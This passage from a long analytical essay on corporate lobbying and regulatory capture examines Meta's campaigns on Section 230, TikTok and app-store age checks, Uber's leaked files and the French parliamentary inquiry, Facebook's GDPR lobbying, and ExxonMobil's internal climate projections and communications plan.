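Congress did not enact Facebook's proposal. JD Supra's *Social Links*, written for Section 230's thirtieth anniversary in 2026, lists several earlier attempts to narrow the law and notes that only FOSTA passed. Some pending bills resemble Facebook's idea. According to Lawfare, the EARN IT Act and the STOP CSAM Act would make protection depend on a platform's efforts against child exploitation. Other legislators want to repeal Section 230 rather than add conditions. In December 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill that would do so two years after the bill's enactment, as the Senate Judiciary Committee announced in *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill to Sunset Section 230 Immunity*.

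The consumer group Public Citizen reported in 2021 that Facebook spent more on lobbying than any other company. Facebook also ran advertisements supporting what it called "thoughtful changes" to Section 230, according to eMarketer's *Zuckerberg's proposed Section 230 reforms would benefit Facebook*. Facebook's calls for regulation did not change the law.

Courts have since done part of what Perault feared Congress would do. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability but does not protect a company from being sued. Techdirt's *section 230* archive describes the ruling as a huge loss, because the law's main benefit was to end bad cases early.

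### The campaign against TikTok

Meta has also campaigned against particular competitors. In March 2022 the Washington Post reported that Meta was paying Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, to turn the public against TikTok, which was drawing teenagers away from Facebook and Instagram. In an email the newspaper obtained, a director at the firm told colleagues to get across that "TikTok is the real threat". The firm placed opinion articles and letters in regional newspapers without disclosing Meta's role, and promoted stories about dangerous TikTok trends, some of which had started on Facebook. Meta's spokesman replied that all platforms, including TikTok, should face scrutiny that matched their growing success.

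In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the American business or see it banned. Members of Congress gave Chinese access to Americans' data as their reason, and they had worried about it for years. Nobody has shown that the consultancy's letters to local newspapers changed a vote.

Meta didn't get rid of TikTok either. Trump repeatedly postponed the ban. In January 2026 ByteDance handed control to a group of mostly American investors but kept a 19.9% stake, and users continued to use the same app.

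The emails are much better evidence of motive than Zuckerberg's testimony, because the people who wrote them did not expect outsiders to read them. They show that Meta paid for an attack on a competitor and that its consultants hid who was paying. On their own, they do not show that Meta was asking for a particular law.

### Making app stores check ages

Meta's more recent campaign does concern particular laws. In November 2023 Antigone Davis, its head of safety, called for federal legislation requiring app stores to get a parent's approval before anyone under 16 downloaded an app. Apple and Google, which run the two main app stores, would have to do the checking. Meta argued that parents would rather deal with approval once, in one place, than separately for every app.

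Utah passed the first such law in March 2025, and Meta, X and Snap issued a joint statement praising it. Texas and Louisiana followed within months. Alabama's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Everett (2026) reports in *Apple and Google's trade group sued Marshall over Meta-backed app store law* that the state's attorney general is asking parents to help write the rules while he defends the law in court. California chose a milder version, in which people enter an age when they set up a device, and both Google and Meta supported it.

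The Texas law has faced the most litigation. A federal judge blocked it in December 2025, shortly before it was due to start. An appeals court lifted the block, and the law took effect on 4 June 2026 (Tech Times, *Texas App Store Age Verification Active*, 2026). In July the Supreme Court declined to stop it (Stanciuc, *Supreme Court won't block Texas app-store age check*, 2026). The appeals court heard arguments on the law itself in August, and the outcome may depend on how the law defines an app store (Sellers, *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks*, 2026).

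Congress has moved more slowly. Senator Mike Lee's national version went to committee in May 2025, and online safety bills were still awaiting action in late August 2026, according to Roll Call's *Kids law needed beyond Meta settlement, backers say* (2026).

Meta's part in these laws is better documented than its part in the TikTok law. Meta has supported them publicly, and Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that it was also helping to fund the Digital Childhood Alliance, a group that campaigned for them as an advocate for children. Kim Carver, who sponsored Louisiana's law, has said that a Meta lobbyist brought forward the proposal. This resembles Yandle's story of the bootleggers and the Baptists, except that here the company with a commercial interest appears to have funded some of the moral advocates.

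Meta has an interest in these laws. It has faced lawsuits over harm to young users, and in 2026 it proposed a very large settlement. If Apple and Google had to establish each user's age, Meta would have less of that work to do and could blame them when a child got through. Apple and Google have the opposite interest, and say the laws would make them collect sensitive information from everyone, including adults downloading a weather app. According to *Apple, Google lobby lawmakers to remove liability from draft online safety bills* (McConvey, 2026), they have also lobbied to limit their own liability.

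These laws do not fit the narrow sense of capture very well, because the companies that bear most of the cost are two of the largest in the world. But they also affect smaller firms. Texas requires app makers, too, to handle the age information they receive, with penalties of up to $10,000, and Apple created four software tools for this. The work is harder for someone who makes a game alone than for Meta, which can assign a team of engineers to it.

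### Oil companies and methane

Methane, the main component of natural gas, leaks from wells and pipelines. Over 20 years a tonne of it warms the planet more than 80 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2016 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the first federal limits on methane from new oil and gas wells. When the Trump administration proposed to remove them, Shell, BP and ExxonMobil said publicly that the government should keep regulating methane. The Independent Petroleum Association of America, which represents smaller producers, wanted the limits removed. The EPA removed them in 2020, and Congress restored them in 2021.

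Shell, BP and ExxonMobil opposed the removal in public, but they were also paying members of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade group, which supported it. This was not clear from their statements alone. The institute changed its position in early 2021, around the time Biden took office.

Small producers had reason to object. If inspecting a well for leaks costs $2,400 a year and oil sells for $60 a barrel, inspections take about 1.1% of the revenue from a well that pumps 10 barrels a day, but only about 0.01% from one that pumps 1,000. However, exempting small wells would defeat much of the purpose of inspections. Mark Omara and colleagues estimated in 2022 that low-production wells supplied about 6% of American oil and gas but caused roughly half of the methane emissions from well sites.

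The economics of raising rivals' costs don't really fit oil, though the large companies' support for regulation looks like an example. In Salop and Scheffman's model, the large firm gains because its competitors sell less and the price goes up. Oil sells on a world market, and America's low-production wells supply only about 1% of it, so closing many of them would hardly change the price that ExxonMobil receives. The large companies' own explanation is more convincing. They sell natural gas as a cleaner fuel than coal, and leaks undermine that claim whichever company is responsible. Some of the same companies have endorsed a carbon tax, and a secret recording suggests less flattering motives for that.

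In March 2024 the EPA published much stricter rules, which covered existing wells for the first time. Texas and other states sued, and in October the Supreme Court refused to suspend the rules. After Trump returned to office, the EPA said it would reconsider them. During 2025 it postponed several of the main deadlines to January 2027, even though some of the world's largest oil companies had publicly supported the rules. One of these was the deadline for states to submit plans for existing wells. Congress also delayed a separate charge on methane emissions until 2034.

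### What a public position can prove

A public statement is useful as a dated record of a company's position. Other people can compare it with the company's lobbying, its trade group's arguments and its later conduct. Such a comparison revealed the contradiction over methane.

Zuckerberg's 2021 testimony is consistent with believing in the reform, wanting to hurt Twitter, or trying to get through a hostile hearing. All three could have been true at once, so the testimony does not prove his motive. It would have been stronger evidence that he believed in the reform if supporting the plan had required Facebook to give something up, but a company risks very little by endorsing a bill that has not been written.

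A company's public support for a law that passes also does not prove that the company helped pass it. Texas passed a law to protect children online in 2023, before Meta began its campaign for app-store checks, and trade associations that included Meta sued to block it. Texas might well have regulated app stores without Meta's encouragement.

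## Leaked and internal documents: Uber, Facebook and ExxonMobil

Like the emails about Meta's campaign against TikTok, the private papers of Uber, Facebook and ExxonMobil are better evidence of what the companies wanted than their public statements are. A former lobbyist gave Uber's papers to a newspaper, a British parliamentary committee seized Facebook's from a businessman who was suing the company, and journalists tracked down many of ExxonMobil's. They all had their own reasons for wanting the papers, which affects what the papers can prove.

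### The Uber Files

Mark MacGann was Uber's chief lobbyist for Europe, the Middle East and Africa from 2014 to 2016. In January 2022 he met Guardian journalists in Geneva and brought two suitcases of material, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The Guardian's *Uber Broke Laws, Duped Police and Secretly Lobbied Governments, Leak Reveals* reports that the leak contained more than 124,000 documents from 2013 to 2017, including over 83,000 emails and text messages. The newspaper shared them with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), and more than 180 journalists spent months searching them. The first stories appeared on 10 July 2022, and MacGann named himself as the source a day later.

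ICIJ refused to publish the whole archive because it does not release personal data in bulk. That is reasonable, but outsiders cannot check what the journalists left out. MacGann was also not a neutral source. Fortune (2022) notes that he took part in decisions at the highest level and that the files contain few objections from him. Uber said he had come forward only after collecting €550,000 in a dispute over his pay.

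A spokeswoman for Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder and chief executive until 2017, questioned whether some documents were authentic and complained that ICIJ would not let her see them. Uber admitted to "mistakes" and "missteps", so it probably did not think the messages were forgeries.

### Operating without permission

It was publicly known by 2014 that Uber often started service before it had permission, as it did in Virginia. The files show that its managers knew the service was illegal in some places. Staff wrote of the company's "other than legal status" in countries including Turkey, Spain, Sweden, France and Germany. During attempts to shut the service down in Thailand and India, Nairi Hourdajian, the head of global communications, told a colleague, "we're just fucking illegal".

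When a consultant asked for guidance on the Polish launch in 2014, MacGann replied that there were no case studies. Uber simply launched, he wrote, and then faced a regulatory and legal storm. One internal presentation included a slide called the "pyramid of shit", which showed driver lawsuits, regulatory investigations, administrative procedures and direct litigation.

In its defence, Uber says that no rules for ride-sharing existed when it started and that transport laws were out of date. Kalanick's spokeswoman added that competition in the taxi industry had been "historically outlawed". Taxi laws in many cities did protect existing owners, which is an argument for changing those laws, but the managers who wrote these messages plainly thought that the existing law applied to them.

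Some managers also saw attacks on Uber drivers as useful for lobbying. After masked men assaulted drivers in Amsterdam in March 2015, staff encouraged the victims to file police reports and passed the reports to a newspaper. One manager proposed to "keep the violence narrative going for a few days, before we offer the solution". In January 2016, when colleagues warned Kalanick that a counter-protest in Paris might expose drivers to violence, he answered that it was worth it because "violence guarantee[s] success". His spokeswoman said he never suggested exploiting violence at the expense of drivers' safety. Uber said that nobody at the company had ever been happy about violence against a driver.

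### The kill switch

Between late 2014 and late 2015, police and inspectors raided several Uber offices. Uber responded by cutting the office computers off from its servers, so that investigators who seized a laptop would find little on it. Staff called this the kill switch, and during a raid in Amsterdam Kalanick wrote, "Please hit the kill switch ASAP." ICIJ found that Uber used it during raids in France, the Netherlands, Belgium, Romania, Hungary and India.

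Uber also tried to identify officials who were ordering rides to gather evidence, and could show them a fake version of the app with cars that never arrived. Staff discussed blocking the app around police stations in Denmark.

Kalanick's spokeswoman called the switch a normal way to protect intellectual property and passengers' privacy. She said that it deleted nothing, that Uber's lawyers had approved it, and that nobody had ever charged Kalanick with obstructing justice. Uber conceded that such software "should never have been used to thwart legitimate regulatory actions" and said it had not used it that way since 2017. The messages fit Uber's account better than Kalanick's. In March 2015, while about 25 police officers were in the Paris office, MacGann reported that access had been cut immediately, "so the police won't be able to get much if anything".

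None of this is regulatory capture, but the lobbying that went on at the same time comes closer.

### Meetings, investors and paid research

One Uber document proposed a budget of $90 million for lobbying and related work in 2016. Uber and an advisory firm listed more than 1,850 politicians, officials, think tanks and citizens' groups to influence in 29 countries and the European Union. ICIJ counted more than 100 meetings between executives and public officials from 2014 to 2016, including 12 undisclosed meetings with the European Commission. Uber's lobbyists asked officials to drop investigations, write new taxi laws and relax background checks on drivers. The Guardian found that six British cabinet ministers held undisclosed meetings with Uber, though it could not tell whether the rules required the ministers to declare them.

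Kalanick met Joe Biden, then US vice-president, at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2016. Biden changed his speech that day to mention a chief executive who was about to add two million jobs, but the files do not link the meeting to any change in American law.

Uber also let influential people buy shares. MacGann wrote that Uber did not need money from Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, but that he could be a useful ally in France. Arnault invested $5 million.

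The clearest example of influence that public lobbying registers would have missed is that of Neelie Kroes, a former Dutch transport minister who left the European Commission in late 2014. Commission rules barred her from lobbying her old colleagues for 18 months, and the Commission refused her request to join a paid Uber advisory board during that period. According to the leaked documents, she still pressed members of the Dutch government to make the regulator and police "back off" an investigation of Uber's Amsterdam office. MacGann told colleagues that her name should never appear on a document. After the 18 months, Kroes joined the board, and Uber offered her $200,000 to chair it. She says that she had no formal or informal role at Uber before then, and that an unpaid job with a Dutch start-up organisation required her to deal with businesses and officials.

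Uber also paid academics. The economist Alan Krueger, who had chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, co-wrote a study of Uber's drivers with the company's head of economic research, and the respected National Bureau of Economic Research issued it as a working paper. The study disclosed that Krueger was a consultant to Uber while drafting it. The leak revealed how much Uber paid, as reported in Axios' *$100K got Uber research published in prestigious outlet* (2022), and a Guardian reporter called the research part of a "production line of political ammunition". Krueger had died in 2019, so he could not respond. The payment does not prove the findings wrong, but it is a good reason for other economists to check them.

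The Guardian wrote that Uber's efforts had "mixed results". Uber got some governments to rewrite their laws, but taxi industries, local competitors and unsympathetic politicians blocked it elsewhere. When Olaf Scholz, then mayor of Hamburg, insisted on a minimum wage for drivers, an Uber executive called him "a real comedian".

Even an apparent victory can be hard to interpret. In October 2015 police in Marseille suspended Uber's most popular service in parts of the city. The company appealed to Emmanuel Macron, then the economy minister, and 12 days later a new order limited the ban to unlicensed drivers. Uber's internal weekly update reported "Ban reversed" and credited the company's "intense pressure". The authorities denied any pressure from Macron's ministry. Uber's staff had an obvious interest in taking credit for the change, as did the officials in denying that they had been pressed.

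### Facebook and Europe's privacy law

Facebook's internal documents surfaced because of a lawsuit. A small company called Six4Three had made an app that found photographs of users' friends in swimwear, and it sued when Facebook cut off the data the app needed. Six4Three's founder, Ted Kramer, obtained the documents through the case, and in late 2018 a British parliamentary committee forced him to hand them over. The committee was investigating how Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had got hold of Facebook users' data.

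In March 2019, Computer Weekly and the Observer reported on part of the cache that the committee had not published. Computer Weekly's *Facebook asked George Osborne to influence EU data protection law* describes a "highly confidential" memo by Marne Levine, then Facebook's vice-president of global public policy. The memo covers the company's lobbying at Davos in 2013, when European governments were negotiating what became the General Data Protection Regulation.

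Facebook's executives asked George Osborne, the British finance minister, to be "even more active and vocal" about the proposal. They praised his government's study of the proposal's costs, which he thought were underestimated. Osborne has since said that he did not lobby the European Union as a result. The executives also told Enda Kenny, the Irish prime minister, that the proposal threatened jobs and growth. Ireland was about to spend six months chairing the negotiations between governments. According to the memo, Kenny replied that Ireland could exercise significant influence, even though it was technically supposed to be neutral.

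A letter from Sheryl Sandberg to Kenny, which the Irish Independent obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, supports this part of the memo. Writing after Davos the following year, she thanked him because he and his staff had "really internalised our concerns", and warned that changes to data protection or tax laws might lead Facebook to consider "different options for future investment". Her thanks do not prove that the Irish changed the text of the law, since people flatter those they want more from, but the threat to invest elsewhere is harder to explain as politeness.

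The memo also describes how Facebook failed to win over Viviane Reding, the commissioner in charge of the law. She kept telling its team that the law would happen whether they liked it or not. Levine wrote that an attempt to win her over at a dinner about women in business "backfired a bit". The regulation passed in 2016, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide sales.

Facebook lobbied other governments too. It wanted a letter from Canada promising not to claim jurisdiction over foreigners' data if the company built a data centre there. Sandberg told the industry minister that Facebook had other options, and he agreed to send the letter by the end of the day. In Washington, Facebook's staff met Steve Scalise, a Republican congressman, and later invited him to the company's headquarters. Scalise then gave a speech warning that privacy regulation threatened internet freedom, and Levine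 commented that the visits "had their desired effect!" Scalise may well have held this view of regulation already, since a technology company's lobbyists would choose to invite politicians who dislike regulation.

Facebook replied that Six4Three's side had "cherry-picked" the documents, and that it could not discuss the details because a California court had sealed them. Six4Three did want to embarrass Facebook, but European Commission records, which the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory obtained separately, support the same conclusion. They cover 2015 to early 2018 and show Facebook pushing back against privacy laws and rules on illegal content, according to IAPP's *Advocates publish European Commission records of Facebook lobbying*.

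Zuckerberg's article asking other countries to adopt something like the European law appeared four weeks after the Observer's story. The article looks hypocritical, though the company could have changed its mind. Once Facebook had paid to comply in Europe, similar laws elsewhere would cost it less than laws that differed from country to country. In 2013 its executives had already wanted a single European standard, provided it was "not overly prescriptive".

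The memo weakens the theory that Facebook sought the European law as protection against smaller companies. In 2013 Facebook's executives saw the law as a threat to their business, so if it later favoured large firms, the company had not planned that. Facebook resisted first and adapted later, as Peltzman thought industries often do.

### What Exxon's scientists predicted

ExxonMobil's internal papers are older, and they include numbers that researchers can check. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes collected all 32 internal company documents on global warming that they knew to be public, along with 72 peer-reviewed publications by company scientists. Seven internal memos, written between 1977 and 1985, and five of the peer-reviewed papers contained forecasts of future temperature. Together they included 16 projections, 12 of them from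 models that Exxon's scientists had built or run, usually with academic partners.

Supran and colleagues digitised the graphs and compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019. They counted a projection as accurate if its trend differed from the observed trend by no more than the margin of error, using a 95% confidence interval.

A model can also get the temperature right by luck, if it expects too much carbon dioxide but underestimates the warming that each tonne causes. A further test corrects for this by using radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, measured in watts per square metre:

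implied warming from doubled carbon dioxide = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing, in watts per square metre, that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. If the world warmed by 1°C while forcing rose by 2 watts per square metre, the implied warming from a doubling would be 1.85°C.

Some documents gave high and low scenarios in the same graph, so the researchers also counted each graph or table once.

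| Test | Accurate, out of 16 projections | Accurate, out of 12 graphs and tables |
|---|---|---|
| Warming over time | 10 (63%) | 10 (83%) |
| Warming relative to forcing | 12 (75%) | 9 (75%) |

ExxonMobil's projections averaged 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade. Eighteen projections by academic and government scientists from 1970 to 2007 averaged 0.19°C.

The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its errors with those of a forecast of no warming. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one no better than the no-warming forecast scores zero. Suppose the world warms by 0.19°C a decade and a model predicted 0.25°C. The model is off by 0.06°C a decade and the no-warming forecast by 0.19°C, so the score is 1 − 0.06/0.19, or 68%. Exxon's projections averaged 67%, and those from its own models 72% or 75%, depending on the test. The independent projections averaged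 69%.

The results are uneven. The earliest projection, from 1977, predicted too much warming and scored 22% on temperature. It did worse than the no-warming forecast on the test that adjusts for forcing. Projections with wide error bars also pass the accuracy test more easily. Still, the company's forecasts were about as good as those of the best independent scientists, so it could not reasonably claim ignorance.

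Five of the 12 documents were peer-reviewed, so Exxon did not hide this science from other scientists. The internal memos matter because they show that the company's managers knew about it too. James Black, an Exxon scientist, briefed the corporation's management committee in 1977. A 1982 briefing, marked proprietary, went to a wide circle of managers. Its graph implied that the world would be 1.3°C warmer with carbon dioxide at 600 parts per million than at 450. In 2015 Rex Tillerson, then chief executive, said that nobody really knew the difference between those two levels because "the models simply are not that good".

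Two of the three researchers, Supran and Oreskes, have advised on lawsuits against oil companies, including Exxon. That is a reason to look closely at the study, and anyone can, because the projections are public and the tests are those climate scientists apply to their own models. Exxon said that people who claim "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions. When journalists first published many of the memos in 2015, the company accused them of cherry-picking statements and pointed out that it had continued to fund climate research. Supran and colleagues avoided cherry-picking by using everything they could find, but nobody outside the company knows what remains in its files.

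### The 1998 communications plan

Exxon's strategy memos are better evidence that it tried to influence the law than its accurate climate forecasts, which do not show this. In testimony to the Senate Budget Committee, Supran quoted memos from 1988 and 1989 that advised the company to "emphasize the uncertainty" in climate science and to talk more about the costs of acting.

In December 1997 the Clinton administration agreed to the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions. The following April, Joe Walker of the American Petroleum Institute circulated a draft plan to turn the American public against it. *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (Walker, 1998) lists 13 contributors, including one representative each from Exxon, Chevron and the electricity firm Southern Company. Most of the others came from conservative and free-market campaign groups.

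The group thought industry had been wrong to argue only about costs, because this made opponents of the treaty look selfish. It commissioned or obtained a survey of 1,100 "informed Americans", in which 58% said they would be more likely to oppose the treaty after hearing that some scientists doubted humans were changing the climate. The group therefore planned to spread doubt by recruiting and training five scientists who were new to the debate, briefing science writers in the 20 largest media markets, setting up a "data center" in Washington and sending materials to schools. It defined victory as average citizens recognising uncertainties in climate science, and this recognition becoming part of the "conventional wisdom".

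The budget was $600,000 for the media campaign (not counting advertisements), $300,000 for direct outreach and $5 million for the centre over at least two years. The draft also contained a measurement plan, which would count sceptical articles, radio appearances, and the teachers and students reached.

According to the plan, it was unknown whether the climate was changing at all. Exxon's own scientists had published another projection of warming the year before.

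This is strong evidence of intent, but only for the people who drafted the plan. Walker's covering memo called it a draft and asked for comments. The group still had to find a "plan champion" to approach funders, and the petroleum institute was only on a list of potential funders. Someone leaked the memo to the New York Times within weeks. Some of the same organisations campaigned against climate policy for years afterwards, but it is harder to say how much of that came from the plan.

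The Kyoto treaty was also in trouble before anyone drafted the plan. In July 1997 the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against signing any climate agreement that would seriously harm the economy or exempt developing countries, and Clinton never asked it to ratify the treaty. The memo does not show what climate lobbying achieved, though researchers have tried to estimate it.

Exxon publicly acknowledged in 2006 that burning fossil fuels contributes to climate change. *Inside Exxon's Strategy to Downplay Climate Change* (Matthews and Eaton, 2023) reports, based on later internal documents, that its executives still privately discussed how to play down the problem.

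### The carbon-tax recording

Exxon had publicly supported a carbon tax since 2009. Economists generally favor one, and a carbon tax on all fuels would hurt coal more than oil or gas. In the spring of 2021, reporters from Unearthed, the investigative arm of Greenpeace UK, posed as recruiters and interviewed Keith McCoy, a senior Exxon lobbyist in Washington, over Zoom. Britain's Channel 4 News broadcast the recording on 30 June.

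McCoy said there was no appetite for a carbon tax and called it "a nonstarter", according to Offshore Engineer's *Exxon Lobbyist Duped by Greenpeace Says Climate Policy was a Ploy*. He said "the cynical side of me" knew that, "but it gives us a talking point". In other words, Exxon could safely support the tax because Congress would never pass it. McCoy also said that Exxon had fought "aggressively" against some of the science and had joined "shadow groups" to oppose early climate efforts, according to the House Oversight Committee's (2021) request to interview him.

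Darren Woods, Exxon's chief executive, apologised. He said the comments in no way represented the company's position, including its "firm commitment" to carbon pricing, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2021). McCoy said he was deeply embarrassed and had fallen for a deception. The Climate Leadership Council, which Exxon had joined to promote a carbon tax, suspended the company's membership.

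House Oversight Committee Republicans (2021) objected that Greenpeace had released only edited excerpts, and reasonably asked for the full video and an unedited transcript so that people could judge the context. McCoy also believed he was talking to recruiters, so he may have exaggerated how shrewd he and his employer were. He was describing his own view of the company's motive, and no published Exxon document gives the same reason for backing the tax.

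Even so, his explanation is plausible because it fits the public record. Exxon had supported the tax for 12 years, and Congress had never come close to passing one, so Exxon had given up almost nothing by supporting it. Facebook was in a similar position with its proposal for Section 230, though no recording has shown what its lobbyists said about it in private.

### Why rivals hardly appear

Nearly all of these papers concern rules the companies wanted to escape. Uber broke taxi laws and lobbied to change them, Facebook tried to soften a privacy law, and the oil industry's planners tried to prevent a treaty from taking effect. Their successes would count as corrosive capture in Carpenter and Moss's terms if the public lost by them. In the 1998 plan, the oil industry's planners hoped to build a "barrier" in schools against future "Kyoto-like measures", and it would have protected every oil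 company equally.

Facebook's papers contain a partial exception. In 2012 the company briefed Joaquín Almunia, the European competition commissioner, about Google. He later told Sandberg at Davos that the Commission was considering an investigation into Android, Google's phone software, and Facebook arranged further meetings. Encouraging an investigation of a larger rival is a way of using regulation against a competitor, but an investigation of Google would not have kept start-ups out.

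Another document from the Six4Three cache shows Facebook using its control of data to shut out a competitor without government help. When Twitter launched its video app Vine in 2013, Zuckerberg approved a proposal to stop Vine from using Facebook's data to find a user's friends.

Companies may seek protection from competitors more often than these documents show. MacGann left Uber in 2016, when it was still a newcomer fighting taxi owners in most of the countries he covered, so his files would not show what it wanted once it was established. Journalists and lawyers searched Exxon's papers for climate science and had no reason to look for memos about small refiners. People also tend to leak what shocks them, such as hiding evidence from the police. A company's request for a slightly higher licence fee is legal and dull, and few employees would risk their careers to expose it.

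Company papers also rarely record why an official made a decision. Levine could report what Osborne and Kenny said to her, but she was not present when their governments settled their positions. An official inquiry has a better chance of finding out how those governments decided.

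## Official inquiries: Uber in France and offshore drilling in the United States

The journalists who published the Uber Files had no power to make anyone explain the Uber messages they had read. A commission of inquiry of the French National Assembly, the lower house of parliament, can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a witness who lies risks prosecution. The Assembly created one at the end of January 2023. In six months it heard 120 people, including Uber's past and present managers and the ministers who had dealt with the taxi disputes.

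Party politics shaped the inquiry from the start. La France insoumise, a left-wing party, proposed it, and the original title referred to the role of the President of the Republic. Because of objections that parliament may not investigate a sitting president, *Amendement n° 23* (Simonnet, 2022) changed this to the role of the economy minister of the time, a post Macron had held. Haddad, Gouffier-Cha and colleagues (2022) argued in *Amendement n° 28* that an inquiry was the wrong format. Benjamin Haddad, a member of Macron's party, then became the commission's chairman, and Danielle Simonnet became its rapporteur, the member who writes the report. The commission heard neither Macron nor Kalanick, and its steering committee refused to call any of Macron's former advisers.

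### A cut in drivers' training

In France only taxis may pick up passengers in the street. Private-hire drivers, including Uber's, must wait for a booking. Under a 2013 order they also had to complete 250 hours of training, which made it harder for Uber to recruit drivers. In February 2014 Uber launched UberPop in Paris, which let people with no professional licence carry passengers in their own cars. A court convicted the company over UberPop that October, but Uber appealed and kept the service running.

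Simonnet (2023), in *Commission d'enquête relative aux révélations des Uber files*, reconstructs what happened next, mostly from Uber's messages. Macron met Kalanick at the economy ministry on 1 October 2014, after a Google lobbyist asked the ministry to receive him. The meeting did not appear in Macron's official diary. After a second meeting, in January 2015, Uber's head in France wrote down a plan that he said he had agreed with Macron and an adviser. A friendly member of parliament would propose looser rules, Uber and Macron would campaign for a "light" licence, and a ministerial order would then cut the requirements. Luc Belot, a Socialist member, submitted four amendments that Uber had drafted. Macron opposed them in the debate but told the Assembly he sympathised.

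On 3 July 2015 Kalanick texted Macron to ask whether Uber could trust Bernard Cazeneuve, the interior minister. Macron replied that Cazeneuve had "accepted the deal" and would calm the taxi drivers, and that he himself would gather everyone to prepare the reform and "correct the law". Uber closed UberPop the same day. In February 2016 three ministries issued an order that reduced driver training to seven hours, which an Uber manager called "a massive achievement".

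Cazeneuve and Manuel Valls, the prime minister at the time, told the inquiry that they knew of no deal. Alain Vidalies, the transport minister, said the government had made none, but he did not rule out one between Macron and Uber. MacGann disliked the word "deal" but described a similar arrangement, testifying that Macron had let Uber understand that he would get it the minimal training it wanted if it ended UberPop.

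Haddad, whose rebuttal appears in the same volume as Simonnet's report, thinks Uber's staff exaggerated their success to impress headquarters, and the company's former head of communications testified that they did. This is a good reason to distrust Uber's internal emails, but it does not explain a text message that Macron wrote himself. Haddad also argued that Simonnet was in effect accusing former ministers of lying under oath. That doesn't follow, because they could truthfully deny knowing about an arrangement Macron had kept to himself. Macron and Uber most probably had an understanding that his colleagues had not agreed to, but its terms are not in the text message, and MacGann is the main witness to them.

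### What changed in French law

Vidalies defended the seven-hour rule on its merits. He said that nobody had been checking the old training courses, and that the order made drivers pass a proper exam instead. Most of the other changes in these years went against Uber:

| Date | Change | Who gained |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | A law bans private-hire drivers from showing customers where they are before a booking, and makes them return to base between trips | Taxis |
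| February 2016 | Training falls from 250 hours to 7 | Uber and similar companies |
| March 2016 | A new order limits exams to one session a month | Taxis |
| December 2016 | A law stops drivers with group-transport licences from doing private-hire work in large towns, from 2018 | Taxis |
| April 2017 | A new order repeals the one of February 2016 | Taxis |

A draft of the February order had already included the limit on exams. Uber and several rival apps lobbied against it and got it removed, but taxi drivers protested and the government put it back within weeks. As Haddad pointed out, Simonnet's account of the deal stops in February and omits this. According to one of Uber's former managers, only 14% of candidates passed the exam introduced under the December 2016 law. MacGann told the inquiry that Uber had spent a lot of money for few concrete results in legislation.

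Uber's requests changed the law in only one respect, and only for about a year. Simonnet is more convincing on enforcement. Almost a decade after the 2014 law, private-hire drivers were still ignoring the ban on showing their location and the duty to return to base. In 2022 the disciplinary panels in Paris suspended only 35 drivers. There is little sign that Macron caused this weak enforcement. The consumer-protection agency opened 16 investigations of the industry between 2013 and 2016, and its former director said she remembered no request to go easy on Uber. The agency that collects social security contributions demanded nearly €5 million from Uber and lost in court on a technicality.

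The inquiry also casts doubt on the claim by Uber's staff that their pressure had reversed the Marseille ban. Laurent Nuñez, the police chief who issued the ban and a second order, testified that nobody had pressured him and that the second order was stricter, because it covered the whole département and every operator. Messages that MacGann handed over after most of the hearings show an Uber lobbyist negotiating with Cazeneuve's office, which told him that Nuñez would probably revise the first order. Uber clearly had access to the people making the decision, but the second order did not obviously help the company.

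Uber was trying to lower a training requirement, which is a barrier to entry. Its rivals joined in the lobbying because any other app could benefit. The protected incumbents were in the taxi industry, where G7, the largest taxi company in France, also lobbied hard. Simonnet blames such companies for a clause in the 2014 law that made drivers who rented their licences self-employed, which spared the licence owners social security contributions. Haddad measures the public's gain by supply. Between 2008 and 2021, the number of taxis rose from about 51,000 to 61,500, and the number of private-hire drivers rose from almost none to 40,000. Simonnet counts the unpaid taxes and contributions and the drivers' poor working conditions as losses, and an inquiry could not settle this disagreement by calling more witnesses.

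### The replies

Macron had responded to the leak a year earlier by saying that he was "proud" of having helped Uber and that the contacts were part of his job, as Fischer-Lauder (2022) reported in *Uber Files*. He said his role as economy minister was to fight mass unemployment, according to AFP's *French president Macron dismisses criticism over Uber contacts*. This is a reasonable defence of meeting Uber, and Valls and Cazeneuve both agreed that an economy minister should meet companies, but it does not explain why the meetings were missing from his diary.

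Simonnet also asked what Macron had received in return. MacGann gave €7,500 to Macron's presidential campaign in each of 2016 and 2017 and helped raise money from others. He said he donated his own money when he no longer had any income from Uber, though in one message offering Macron his help he described himself as still advising Kalanick part-time. Simonnet conceded that the known donations were within the legal limits and that she had no message in which Uber's managers committed to funding the campaign.

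The commission voted on the report behind closed doors on 11 July 2023. If the commission had rejected the report, the Assembly would not have published it. According to the minutes (Assemblée nationale, *Commission d'enquête relative aux révélations des Uber files*, 2023), members of Macron's party complained that the inquiry had uncovered nothing new and that Simonnet's writing was militant, but their group abstained so that people could read the report. Several members from other parties objected to her first proposal, a right for voters to recall elected officials, which had little to do with Uber.

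Her main proposal was that the law should presume platform workers to be employees unless the company proves otherwise. The French government had resisted a European version of this rule. In 2024 the European Union adopted a directive that requires such a presumption but lets each country design its own.

### The Minerals Management Service

In France, the economy ministry wanted to encourage Uber while the interior ministry had to police it, but in American offshore drilling one agency had both kinds of job. From 1982 the Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year in royalties and other payments, and enforced safety rules on the rigs. On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, and the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 men. The oil flowed for 87 days, according to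 the Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017), and about four million barrels escaped.

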